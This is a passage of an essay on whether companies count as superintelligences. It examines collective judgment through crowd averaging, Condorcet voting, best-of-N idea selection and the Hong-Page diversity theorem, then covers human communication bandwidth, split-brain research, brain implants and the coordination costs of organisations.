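The evidence on dismissals fits this, but only weakly. Steve LeCompte, in *Stock Price Impacts of Management Changes*, summarises research on French firms from 1988 to 1992. Shares gained about 0.5% more than expected when a chief executive had to resign, and at least 2% more when the replacement came from outside. Half a percent is a small gain for ending years of supposedly obvious error. Share prices are also hard to interpret. FutureSearch points out that the price may barely move if investors already expected the dismissal. If it surprises them, they may suspect that the board knows something bad that it can't disclose, and the shares may fall even if the decision was right. For reasons like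 these, FutureSearch also forecast companies' earnings three years ahead instead of relying on the immediate price.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Affect Forced CEO Turnover* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that outsiders know things a board doesn't. The study found that dismissals of chief executives depend less on share returns where there is more algorithmic trading, which can crowd other traders' information out of prices. The effect was stronger when that information was more likely to be new to the directors. Boards apparently learn about their own chief executives from the people trading the shares, which makes a company look less like a self-sufficient mind.

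Arbital concludes that companies aren't superintelligences because they aren't efficient. Every person fails this efficiency test too, so failing it doesn't show that a company is less intelligent than a person. The test is also harder to apply than the examples suggest, because a big company has thousands of critics and some of them will be right by luck. To show that the company is inefficient, a critic has to predict its mistakes systematically.

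One commenter on the Arbital article objected that efficiency amounts to being "smarter in every way", while a system could be enormously important, and dangerous, without reaching that level. A reply said that efficiency helps to separate a real superintelligence from much weaker things that people are tempted to put in the same class, such as corporations. Both points seem right. The efficiency test is a good reason not to call Google a superintelligence in the strongest sense, but it doesn't measure how far above or below a human Google is.

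A reply on AI Impacts's page calls efficiency "a relative attribute, not an absolute one", which makes the test more useful. Arbital's definition already includes the words "relative to you", so a company can pass the test relative to one person and fail it relative to another. A shopper probably can't suggest a milk price that would earn a supermarket more than its current price, but an experienced manager at a competing chain might. The reply accepts that companies aren't efficient relative to markets, which combine the knowledge of many more people, but it suggests looking for cases where people tried to control an institution that later became efficient relative to them.

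Bostrom's standard, according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), includes the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and no existing company meets it. But the original argument claims only that companies outperform any individual human, so the fairest comparison is with the best single person.

### Four tasks

By that standard, whether a company is superhuman at a task depends mostly on whether people can divide the task between them. The table compares a large company with the best individual in the world at each task and shows where software changes the result.

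| Task | Does the company exceed the best person? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a phone | Yes, by a wide margin | Specialists can design the screen, battery, radio and software at the same time, and no one person could master them all. |
| Winning a strategy game | No, if people choose the moves | The company can hire the best player, but it has no reliable way to combine several players into a better one. It can win at chess or Go by using a program. |
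| Reacting within a second | No, if a person has to decide | Extra staff don't make anyone think faster, and consulting them takes time. Software can react much faster than a person in a narrow area such as share trading. |
| Finding a new theory | Probably not through numbers alone | More people can test more ideas, but somebody still has to have the central insight. A company that employs the right person may do no better than that person would alone. |

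## What pooling many people's answers can gain

When people can't divide a task, each of them can attempt the whole of it, and the group can then average their answers, take a vote, or keep the best one. Each method can do much better than a typical member, but adding people soon stops helping if the members tend to make the same mistakes.

### Averaging guesses

Averaging suits questions with a numerical answer, such as how many sweets are in a jar. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If the errors are unrelated and each person's error has a standard deviation of s, which is roughly its typical size, the average of N guesses has a typical error of s/√N. For example, if people typically miss by 100 sweets, the average of 100 guesses typically misses by 10.

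Usually, though, people share some of their errors. Perhaps they all see the jar from the same side and miss the same hollow at the back. Let r be the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Each person's error then has a shared part with variance rs² and a private part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by N but doesn't reduce the shared part, because every guess contains it. The variance of the average is therefore

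s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

With r = 0.3, the average of 100 guesses typically misses by 55 sweets, and so does the average of a million. Dividing s² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the crowd's. That number is 2.7 for ten people, and it cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, for any crowd. A single expert whose typical error was half everyone else's would be more accurate than the average of a crowd of any size.

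Another result, the Diversity Prediction Theorem, holds exactly for any set of guesses. The crowd's squared error equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose a jar holds 900 sweets and three people guess 600, 900 and 1,500. Their average is 1,000, so the crowd's squared error is 10,000. The members' squared errors average 150,000, and the variance of their guesses is 140,000. By this measure, the crowd can never do worse than its members do on average, but it can do worse than its best member, who here guessed exactly right.

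People often cite the theorem as a reason to want varied guessers. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that ability and diversity don't play equal roles in it. A crowd whose members are all nearly right must be nearly right too, but one whose guesses vary a lot may still be badly wrong, because more varied guesses usually mean larger individual errors.

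### Taking a vote

The classic result on voting, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, applies when a question has two possible answers and each voter is independently right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With a probability of 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. On average about 61 of the 101 vote correctly, and chance rarely moves that number by more than ten, so it seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

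By the same arithmetic, if each voter has only a 0.4 probability of being right, a majority vote among 101 people is right just 2% of the time.

Correlation between votes can make a majority much less accurate, even when most voters are fairly good. Suppose 70% of the questions in a quiz are straightforward, and each voter gets them right three times in four. The other 30% are misleading, such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and each voter gets them right only one time in four. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between two people's votes is only about 0.22. But a group of 101 will get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its majority is right about 70% of the time, compared with 98% if the votes were independent. A million voters would do no better than 70%.

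It takes about 41 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time to match one person who is right 90% of the time. In the quiz with misleading questions, no number of voters can match that person.

### Keeping the best suggestion

Averaging and voting are of little use when a group needs a new idea. The average of two good bridge designs may well be a bad bridge, and people can't vote for a design that nobody has proposed. The group can instead use best-of-N selection, collecting N suggestions and keeping the one judged best. Miles simulated this method to see how much a company gains by asking more people.

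He assumed that the quality of suggestions follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of suggestions score between 80 and 120, and one in 44 scores above 140. If the suggestions are independent and the group always recognises the best one, the chosen suggestion will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in a group of 10 people, 2.5 in a group of 100, 3.2 in a group of 1,000 and 4.9 in a group of a million.

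Miles's video gives average scores of roughly 107 for two people, 125 for 100 and 135 for 1,000. These are too low for his stated assumptions, which give about 111, 150 and 165. His figures fit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12 better than one of 20. His conclusion that returns diminish still holds. The first ten people raise the expected score from 100 to 131, but the next 990 add only 34 points. Miles left viewers to work out the score for seven billion people, which is about 228. For large groups, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N. This is even slower than the growth in software effectiveness under the logarithmic rule that Vinge invented for his scenario.

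Even so, Miles thought a team of a thousand was clearly superintelligent in one sense, because a single person would hardly ever match even its worst ideas. The exact figures support him. The team's best suggestion is below 150 only about twice in a thousand attempts, and a single person's suggestion is above 150 only about six times in a thousand.

The points also measure how rare an idea is, which may be quite different from its value. About one suggestion in 1,700 scores above 165. If the group is looking for a drug and only ideas at that level lead to one that works, going from 150 to 165 could be worth far more than all the earlier gains combined.

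The simulation doesn't show that many people are better than one person with plenty of time, either. One person who could produce a thousand independent suggestions would do just as well, but would take longer. In practice, people tend to repeat themselves, so asking others probably adds variety as well as saving time.

Both of the model's favourable assumptions usually fail, as Miles acknowledged. People with similar training tend to have similar ideas, and judges make mistakes. If the correlation between any two suggestions is 0.5, half the variance is shared, so the suggestions differ less from one another and the expected gain is multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71. If the judge's scores for these suggestions also have a correlation of only 0.5 with true merit, the remaining gain halves, because a high score partly reflects the judge's error. The table gives the expected quality of the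 chosen suggestion.

| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Correlated ideas, perfect judge | Correlated ideas, fallible judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 123 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 134 |

A thousand people working under these conditions reach only 123, about the same as five people with independent ideas and a perfect judge. They would gain more from a better judge than from more colleagues. A perfect judge would take them to 146, while expanding the group to a million people would take them only to 134.

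### Recognising a good idea

A group can't deliberately choose an idea if it can't tell that the idea is good. Miles illustrated this limit with a move by AlphaGo, a Go program built by the AI company DeepMind. In 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that a commentator took it for a mistake, but Miles says it pretty much won the game. He argues that a company playing Go would never have made the move, because even if an employee had suggested it, the strong players in charge would almost certainly have rejected it.

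Good players could still appreciate the move later, when they saw how the game went. Recognising a good idea before trying it is harder, and this matters more when trials are expensive. Anybody can tell that a rocket design needs work after the rocket explodes. Finding the fault in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a rocket that won't explode, so a company can't make up for a lack of good designers by hiring good critics.

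*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) measured how well people recognise answers they failed to find themselves. Its 296 online participants each received one of two kinds of puzzle. Some had to find a route that visited every point in a network once and returned to the start. Such a route is easy to check by tracing it. Others had to choose a winning move in Geography, a game in which two players take turns extending a path until one gets stuck. Checking a move is hard because it means considering every reply the opponent could make, then every answer to those replies, and so on. Fewer than one in five people solved the hard version of either puzzle.

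The participants then judged a correct answer, a wrong answer and their own. Among those who had failed to solve the hard route puzzle, 88% accepted the correct answer and 94% rejected the wrong one. For the hard version of Geography, only 36% accepted the correct answer and 45% rejected the wrong one.

Amir and colleagues used these rates to simulate groups that choose an answer by majority. For the route puzzle, larger groups always did better. For Geography, groups improved up to 12 members and then got worse. Adding people made it more likely that somebody had found the right move, but less likely that most of the others would accept it. Even if everyone who solved the puzzle recognised the right move, fewer than half of all participants would have accepted it, so by Condorcet's arithmetic a majority becomes less likely to accept it as the group grows.

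The participants never talked to one another, and a solver who could explain the winning move might have persuaded more people. The drop in performance also depends on majority voting. Amir and colleagues suggest letting a crowd propose solutions and a smaller panel of experts choose between them, as some companies already do when they invite ideas from the public. The group's success would then be limited by the panel's ability to recognise a good solution.

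Formal proof is near the opposite extreme from move 37, because mathematicians can write a proof in a language that a computer checks line by line. Checking takes no insight, so a group can safely accept a correct proof that none of its other members could have found. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the group intended and decide whether the theorem is worth proving.

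When checking is this reliable, the group needs only one member to succeed. If each of N people independently has a probability p of finding the proof, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand people have a 63% chance and five thousand have a 99% chance. If p is one in a billion, a thousand people have about a one in a million chance. So a large group can make up for a low p, but not if p is too small, and group size makes no difference if p is zero.

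### Diversity and ability

People can also take turns, each starting from the previous person's answer. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare this method with choosing the best of several independent answers. Which method did better depended on the complexity of the problem and on an aspect of the individuals' skill.

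The best-known claim about taking turns comes from Hong and Page (2004), who reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team chosen at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers does better than a team of the pool's best individuals. Page's explanation, in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, was that the best solvers may think alike and so add little to one another. He and Hong used "diversity" to mean different ways of representing and attacking a problem, which needn't match differences in race, gender or age.

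Many readers took the result much further. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that people have used it to argue for democracy over rule by experts, and that a brief to the US Supreme Court cited it in support of diversity in the armed forces.

Hong and Page's main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim and colleagues repeated. The simulation has 2,000 positions in a circle, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each position is a possible answer, and higher ones are better. Each solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. It tries each step in turn, moves only if that takes it higher, and stops when none of its steps does. In a team, the next solver continues from where the last one stopped, and the team finishes when no solver can improve the answer.

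Across 1,000 random landscapes, a team of the nine best individual solvers reached an average height of 92.53, and a team of nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random team won 97.6% of the time, though its average advantage was only about 2%. The best solvers on a landscape tended to use the same steps. On one landscape, for example, all nine solvers' lists included steps 4 and 12, so when one solver got stuck, the others had few new steps to try.

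Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem to explain the result. A small example adapted from Romaniega shows how it works. Four possible answers are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Alice can improve a 25-point answer to 50 and a 75-point answer to 100, but she gets stuck at 50. Bob can only improve 50 to 75, and Carol can only improve 25 to 50. Averaged over the four starting points, Alice scores 75 and the other two score just under 69 each. Alice and Bob together always reach 100, but a second Alice would add nothing because she would also get stuck at 50.

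By the averages in this example, Bob and Carol together outperform Alice, although Romaniega claims that a team without her can't. They turn the three lower starting points into 75-point answers, which gives them an average of just over 81. Two weaker solvers can therefore beat the best one if their abilities complement each other.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. They required that somebody could always move on from an imperfect answer, but the new answer might only be as good as the old one. The theorem becomes true if no two answers have the same value, but Thompson argued that it is then trivial. Hong and Page had assumed that the best solver sometimes fails, that copies of one solver do no better than the original, and that somebody can always improve an imperfect answer. It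 follows almost immediately that a team containing every type of solver beats any number of copies of the best one.

Thompson also argued that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, although Page had presented it as advice for choosing employees. Suppose there are six types of solver and an unlimited supply of copies of each. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six types, but the best fifty from a random draw of 10,000 will probably all be copies of the single best type. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and even fifty similar people would divide the work. Thompson pointed out that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do.

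Thompson objected that the random team in the simulation won because it was random. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists position by position. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity by that measure, they did worse than a typical random team.

Several philosophers and social scientists defended the simulation. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though he valued her discussion of randomness. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended diversity as the explanation. Grim and colleagues gave the most convincing reply. Under Hong and Page's measure, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 are as different as two lists can be, even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams, without any random choice, to cover as many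 different step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly beat the random ones.

But the same study found that the result depends heavily on the problem. When landscapes are completely random, a solver's success on one doesn't predict its success on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby answers had similar values and some solvers did consistently well. Once the landscapes were smooth enough, the team of best solvers did slightly better than the random team. When the solvers had a wider range of step lengths, the random team did better again.

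The philosopher Mayo-Wilson drew a modest conclusion from Hong and Page's model, that logic alone doesn't make picking the best individuals right for every team. It is right for a relay team, whose coach should pick the fastest runners. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. Earlier research gives a rough guide. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity has tended to matter more for estimating quantities, and ability more for hard technical or mathematical problems.

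The model also leaves out the recognition limit. It assumes that all the solvers agree on what every answer is worth and never make an answer worse. In the small example, Alice accepts Bob's improvement immediately, although she could not have found it herself. If she mistook his 75-point answer for a bad one and went back to her own, the pair would score no better than she does alone.

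## How much information passes between human minds

In Hong and Page's simulation, each solver receives the previous solver's answer in full and without error. People have to explain their ideas to one another, usually in words, and a listener can take in only so many words a minute. If far less information passes between minds than within each one, that might explain why even a close team is still a group of separate thinkers.

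### How fast people talk

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known measurement of how fast speech conveys information. The researchers recorded ten speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. The texts described everyday situations and meant much the same in every language. The researchers counted syllables per second, excluding pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. They used large collections of written text to work out how hard it is to predict a syllable from the one before it in the same word. A syllable that could equally well have been any of 256 carries eight bits, because eight yes-or-no questions would identify it.

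Syllables carry 4.8 bits on average in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, but people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less. Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives a mean of about 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about five. Eight hours of non-stop speech at that rate comes to 1.1 million bits, or about 140 kilobytes. A photograph of a car is larger, at a few hundred thousand bytes, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of research on language and the brain. People would convey much less in a real working day, because they stop to breathe, think and listen.

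The figure of 39 bits per second leaves out tone of voice, which can reverse the meaning of "great idea". It also describes people reading fluently in their own language. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports that people speaking a second language talk more slowly and convey less information per syllable, so the rate in a multinational's meetings may be well below 39 bits per second.

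Sign languages suggest that the mouth isn't the main cause of the low rate. *Professional or Amateur?* notes that signers produce about two signs a second and seem to convey meaning about as fast as speakers do, since interpreters can translate between the two as they go. Hands and tongues work very differently, so the limit probably lies mostly in the people using them.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that all deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their standard example is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, such as which key the typist hits, and not how hard.

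The rate hardly changes when people don't have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

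Speech appears to exceed this limit mostly because the two teams count information differently. Coupé and colleagues accounted only for how the previous syllable in the same word helps predict the next. Their method therefore counts "much" like any other syllable, even after "thank you very", when a listener can almost predict it. Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character also accounts for grammar and meaning. From this figure, they calculated a rate of 13 bits per second for a comfortable lecturing speed of 160 words a minute. At that rate, eight hours of speech carries about 47 kilobytes instead of 140.

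| Activity or pathway | Bits per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 | Characters, allowing for how predictable English is |
| Listening to a lecture in English | 13 | The same |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 | The order of the cards |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Characters covered by the eye, at one bit each |
| Reading aloud, 17 languages | 39 | Syllables, allowing only for the previous one in the word |
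| One optic nerve | Up to 100 million | Everything the fibres could carry |
| Light receptors in one eye | 1.6 billion | Everything the cells could carry |

The last two rows show how much the brain discards. Each of the eye's six million cones, the receptors for colour and detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Zheng and Meister therefore put sensory input at around a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much as a person acts on. They say nobody has explained the ratio.

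Some neuroscientists think 10 bits per second is far too low for behaviour as a whole. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing the position of 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes about 465 bits per second. That figure is too high because it treats every combination of positions as equally likely, which is not true of any real body. The objection matters most for skills that people learn by watching, such as planing a door. Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which make up most of what companies do.

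### The link inside one head

The corpus callosum is a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that joins the left and right halves of the brain. If each fibre carried one bit per second, the bundle would carry 200 million bits per second, about five million times as much as speech. At that rate, it could transmit the eight hours of talk in six thousandths of a second.

The figure of one bit per fibre is a guess, chosen to make the multiplication easy. Zheng and Meister estimate that an average neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits per second. That rate would raise the ratio to fifty million. But neighbouring fibres may carry much the same signal, which would lower the total.

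The comparison also counts the fibres' full capacity but only the syllables in the speech. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that an ear receives about 700,000 bits per second at CD quality. Using that figure for speech reduces the callosum's advantage from five million times to under three hundred. The callosum almost certainly has the higher capacity, but the five-million ratio is unreliable.

Surgeons have sometimes cut the callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading, and experiments with these patients show what it normally does. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues asked such patients to stare at a point, then flashed a word or picture to one side, so that only the opposite half of the brain received it. When a word appeared on the left, patients often said they had seen nothing, because the right half usually can't speak. But they could use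 their left hand, which the right half controls, to pick out the object the word named.

In one test, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. His left hand chose a picture of a shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had no access to the real reason, so he made up a sensible one, apparently without noticing.

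Outside the laboratory, these patients usually behave like anyone else. They move their eyes, so both hemispheres soon see the same things, and deeper connections between the halves remain. Researchers still disagree about whether the operation creates two minds. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could say whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and where, but couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. This suggests that the brain needs the callosum to combine details from the two sides, but that losing it may not divide one person into two.

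Cutting the corpus callosum can even help with some tasks. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues asked people to find a target among other shapes on a screen. Split-brain patients searched about twice as fast when the shapes were spread over both sides as when they were all on one side, as though each hemisphere was searching its own half. People with an intact callosum were no faster when the shapes were spread out. The wide link between their hemispheres seems to have made the two search as one, which is slower when a task is easy to divide.

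### Whether thin links keep minds apart

Vinge thought the "tenuous" links between people kept their minds separate. The idea is appealing because the two hemispheres of a brain, which act as one person, have a far wider link than the 39 bits per second between two colleagues.

The evidence from split-brain patients only partly supports the idea. Losing the callosum clearly stops some information from combining, but in daily life a patient still looks a lot like one person. People born without a callosum are even harder to explain by bandwidth alone, because they mostly don't show the classic split-brain effects. Their brains seem to have learned to use other, narrower routes. The hemispheres also share a body, a blood supply and a lifetime of experiences, and colleagues share none of these. Given these other differences, the comparison can't show that bandwidth is the one that matters.

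Speech also conveys more than its bit rate suggests, because people who share a lot of background can refer to things instead of describing them. If two engineers know the same thousand parts, one can say "use the old hinge" and identify the part with about ten bits, even though the drawing of the hinge contains millions. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes this point about conversation in general, where a few words can call up a large body of shared knowledge. Xie and Alanwar compare a language to a codebook in which each word is an index to an entry that both people hold. They describe an experiment in which partners repeatedly had to identify the same abstract figure. At first one of them described it as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but after several rounds "the ice skater" was enough.

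This works much less well for anything new to the listener. An engineer who has never seen the hinge needs the drawing. Suppose a specialist has spent ten years of eight-hour days learning at the full 10 bits per second, about the most anyone could manage. Passing all of it on at the lecturing rate of 13 bits per second would take nearly eight years. Nobody needs to pass on everything they know, but if solving a problem depends on combining many facts spread across several people's heads, those people may not know which facts to mention.

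People also attach slightly different meanings to the same words. Xie and Alanwar report that, among 100 people, common nouns such as "penguin" had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings, and that each person assumed everybody else shared their own meaning. So two departments can easily agree to a "finished" design and mean different things by "finished".

Writing and diagrams get around part of the limit by storing thought outside anyone's head. One person can write a page once and a thousand people can read it, each at 28 to 45 bits per second and each going back over the difficult parts, though the writer works no faster. In another of his 1998 messages, included in the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan argued that paper also helps the writer by taking over some of the remembering, which leaves more of the brain free for creativity and criticism. Words can also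 aid memory. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words, can match a large set of objects one for one, but they fail when they have to hold the quantity in memory.

Mathematics gains the most, because a definition gives a short name to a long idea and later definitions can use that name. Aksenov and colleagues, whose work Xie and Alanwar describe, studied a large library of computer-checked mathematics. They found that the full length of a definition, with every name spelled out, grew exponentially with the number of layers of definitions beneath it, while its length on the page stayed roughly constant. A mathematician can therefore convey an enormous idea to a colleague in one line, if the colleague has spent years learning the names.

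Shared background and writing explain how people who exchange information slowly can still build an airliner together. They don't make the team one mind, because someone still has to read each page and think about it separately. Because people read so slowly, firms have good reason to limit meetings and reports.

### What a wider cable would carry

In 2018 Elon Musk said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aimed to create a high-bandwidth connection between brains and AI, because communicating through fingers was "just too slow". Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this the Musk illusion. People do things one at a time, but because they could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though all thousand are waiting to get out. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would communicate with the computer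 at about 10 bits per second.

Jiang more carefully separates the signals an implant can record, the brain states that software can tell apart, and the things a person chooses to say. More electrodes help with the first two. But the brain also prepares words the person never says and starts actions it then cancels, and a system that sent all of them would be leaking the user's thoughts rather than communicating them. Someone therefore has to select and confirm what is sent, which takes time. Jiang also points out that every existing measurement comes from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of inner thought remains possible, though nobody has shown that one exists.

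Implants have so far been slower than healthy speech. Zheng and Meister describe a system from 2021 that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by their method. In 2025, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease had used a speech implant at home for nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute. This is a wonderful result for a man who could hardly make himself understood, but only about a third of the lecturing speed.

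Paradromics has claimed a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second, from a 2025 test in sheep. The company played the sheep sequences of tones and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. This measures how much information an implant can read from a part of the brain that handles sound. The sheep weren't communicating, so the figure should be grouped with Jiang's brain states and can't be compared with a person's speech.

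Direct links between brains are far slower than speech. In 2014, researchers sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France at about two bits a minute, roughly a thousand times slower. Electrodes on the sender's scalp picked up the signal, and magnetic pulses made the receivers see flashes of light that spelled out each word in code.

BrainNet, published in 2019 by a team at the University of Washington, connected three people at a time to play a simplified version of Tetris. One of them, the receiver, could see the falling block but not the gap it had to fit, and so couldn't tell whether to rotate it. The other two, the senders, could see both. Each sender chose yes (rotate) or no by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different speeds, and electrodes on the scalp detected which. A magnetic pulse then made the receiver see a flash only if the answer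 was yes. After the receiver decided, the senders could see the result and send a correction.

In BrainNet, five groups of three got the block right about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experimenters also made one sender's answers unreliable, and the receivers learned to trust the other. But each sender sent only one bit at a time, and each bit took several seconds. The players had also agreed beforehand what a flash meant, so a tap on the shoulder could have conveyed the same message. BrainNet showed that people can communicate without speech or hearing, but not that two people can share a thought.

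### Two brains without a common code

These experiments connected brains at the point where a person has already settled on an answer. The corpus callosum connects the two halves of a brain much earlier, while each half is still working out what it sees. A cable that joined two people in the same way might escape the 10-bit limit, because it wouldn't have to wait for either of them to decide what to say. But the two brains wouldn't use the same signals for the same things, which would make connecting them difficult.

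Jiang illustrates this with an imagined implant that copies the pattern of activity in one pianist's cortex into another's. To be useful, the pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing, experience and habits of correcting mistakes. It almost certainly wouldn't, because the first pianist's brain spent years adapting to a different body. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether facts would be easier to transfer than skills. The private meanings of "penguin" suggest that even facts would need some translation.

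Different people's brains do have some patterns of activity in common, however. Xie and Alanwar report that when one person tells a story, activity in the listener's cortex comes to follow the speaker's, and that this stops when the listener no longer understands. Researchers have also used a language model to trace a word from the speaker's brain, just before the speaker says it, to the listener's brain just afterwards. English, Chinese and French speakers who heard the same story showed activity that fitted a single map of concepts. Software might use such a map to translate between two brains, but these studies detected only broad similarities in meaning, far short of the detail of a whole thought.

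Brains can also learn a new code. In one experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, blind people learned to see, in a limited way, through a camera connected to a device that pressed its picture onto the skin of their backs. They had never received pictures that way before. The two halves of a single brain presumably learn to use each other's signals in a similar way, over the whole of childhood. Two adults whose brains were connected by a cable with enough capacity might also learn to do this, but they would need long practice together. The more their brains adapted to each other, the harder it would be to replace one of them with a new colleague.

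## How organisations coordinate, and what size costs them

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people, 4,950 for a hundred and almost half a million for a thousand. In a large organisation, most of these pairs cannot talk regularly, because people exchange information too slowly. If every pair in a company of ten talked for half an hour a week, each person would spend four and a half hours a week talking. In a company of a hundred, each would spend nearly fifty hours, which is more than a normal working week.

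### Why extra programmers can delay a project

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he used the formula for pairs to help explain why large programming projects run late. His best-known conclusion, Brooks's law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, and their manager hires five more. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing because they are learning the project, and teaching them takes up half the original team's time, so the team does five programmer-months of work instead of ten. If all fifteen then worked at full speed, they would do the remaining fifteen programmer-months in the second month and finish when the original ten would have. But fifteen people form 105 pairs instead of 45, and the extra communication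 makes them late.

If the project had ten months left, the same five recruits would cut that to a little over seven, not counting time spent in extra meetings. Brooks admitted his law was an oversimplification, and it applies mainly to projects that are nearly due.

Hierarchy removes most of the links. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495, with 450 within teams and 45 between leaders. But a question from someone in one team to someone in another then has to pass through both leaders, who may misunderstand it or forget to pass it on.

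Modular design removes links by changing the product. Engineers divide it into parts and agree on how the parts will connect. Each team can then change the inside of its own part without telling anyone. A kettle maker needn't talk to the power station, because both follow the same standard for voltage and plugs. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should see only the connections to other people's parts. Brooks at first wanted every programmer to see the whole project's workings, but twenty years later he conceded that Parnas had been right.

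Modular design works less well when the parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. For example, if the best aircraft design puts the fuel tank inside the wing, two teams that have already agreed to keep them separate are unlikely to find that design.

### A hierarchy that reads a thousand proposals

A well-designed hierarchy can take in a lot of information quickly. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Roy Radner (1993) treated managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a firm by how many managers it needed and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

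Suppose a company wants the best of 1,024 proposed projects. A manager takes one unit of time, perhaps ten minutes, to read a proposal and compare it with the best one so far. A lone manager needs 1,024 units. Thirty-two managers can do it like this:

1. Each reads 32 proposals and keeps the best, which takes 32 units.
2. Sixteen managers hand their favourites to the other sixteen, who each compare the new proposal with their own. This takes one unit.
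3. Eight of those sixteen hand their favourites to the other eight, and so on, until one manager holds a single winner. Getting from 32 favourites to one takes five rounds in all.

The job takes 37 units. In general, P managers take N/P + log₂P units to process N items, where log₂P is the number of times P can be halved before it reaches one. With 512 managers the delay falls to 11 units, and hiring more doesn't reduce it further. Doubling the number of proposals adds only one unit to this minimum, so a large enough firm could choose among a million proposals in about 21 units.

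The shape of the hierarchy matters too. If 32 managers reported directly to one boss, each would need 32 units to read a share of the proposals, and the boss would need another 32 to read their favourites. In Radner's design, the person at the top reads proposals along with everyone else and then hears from only five people.

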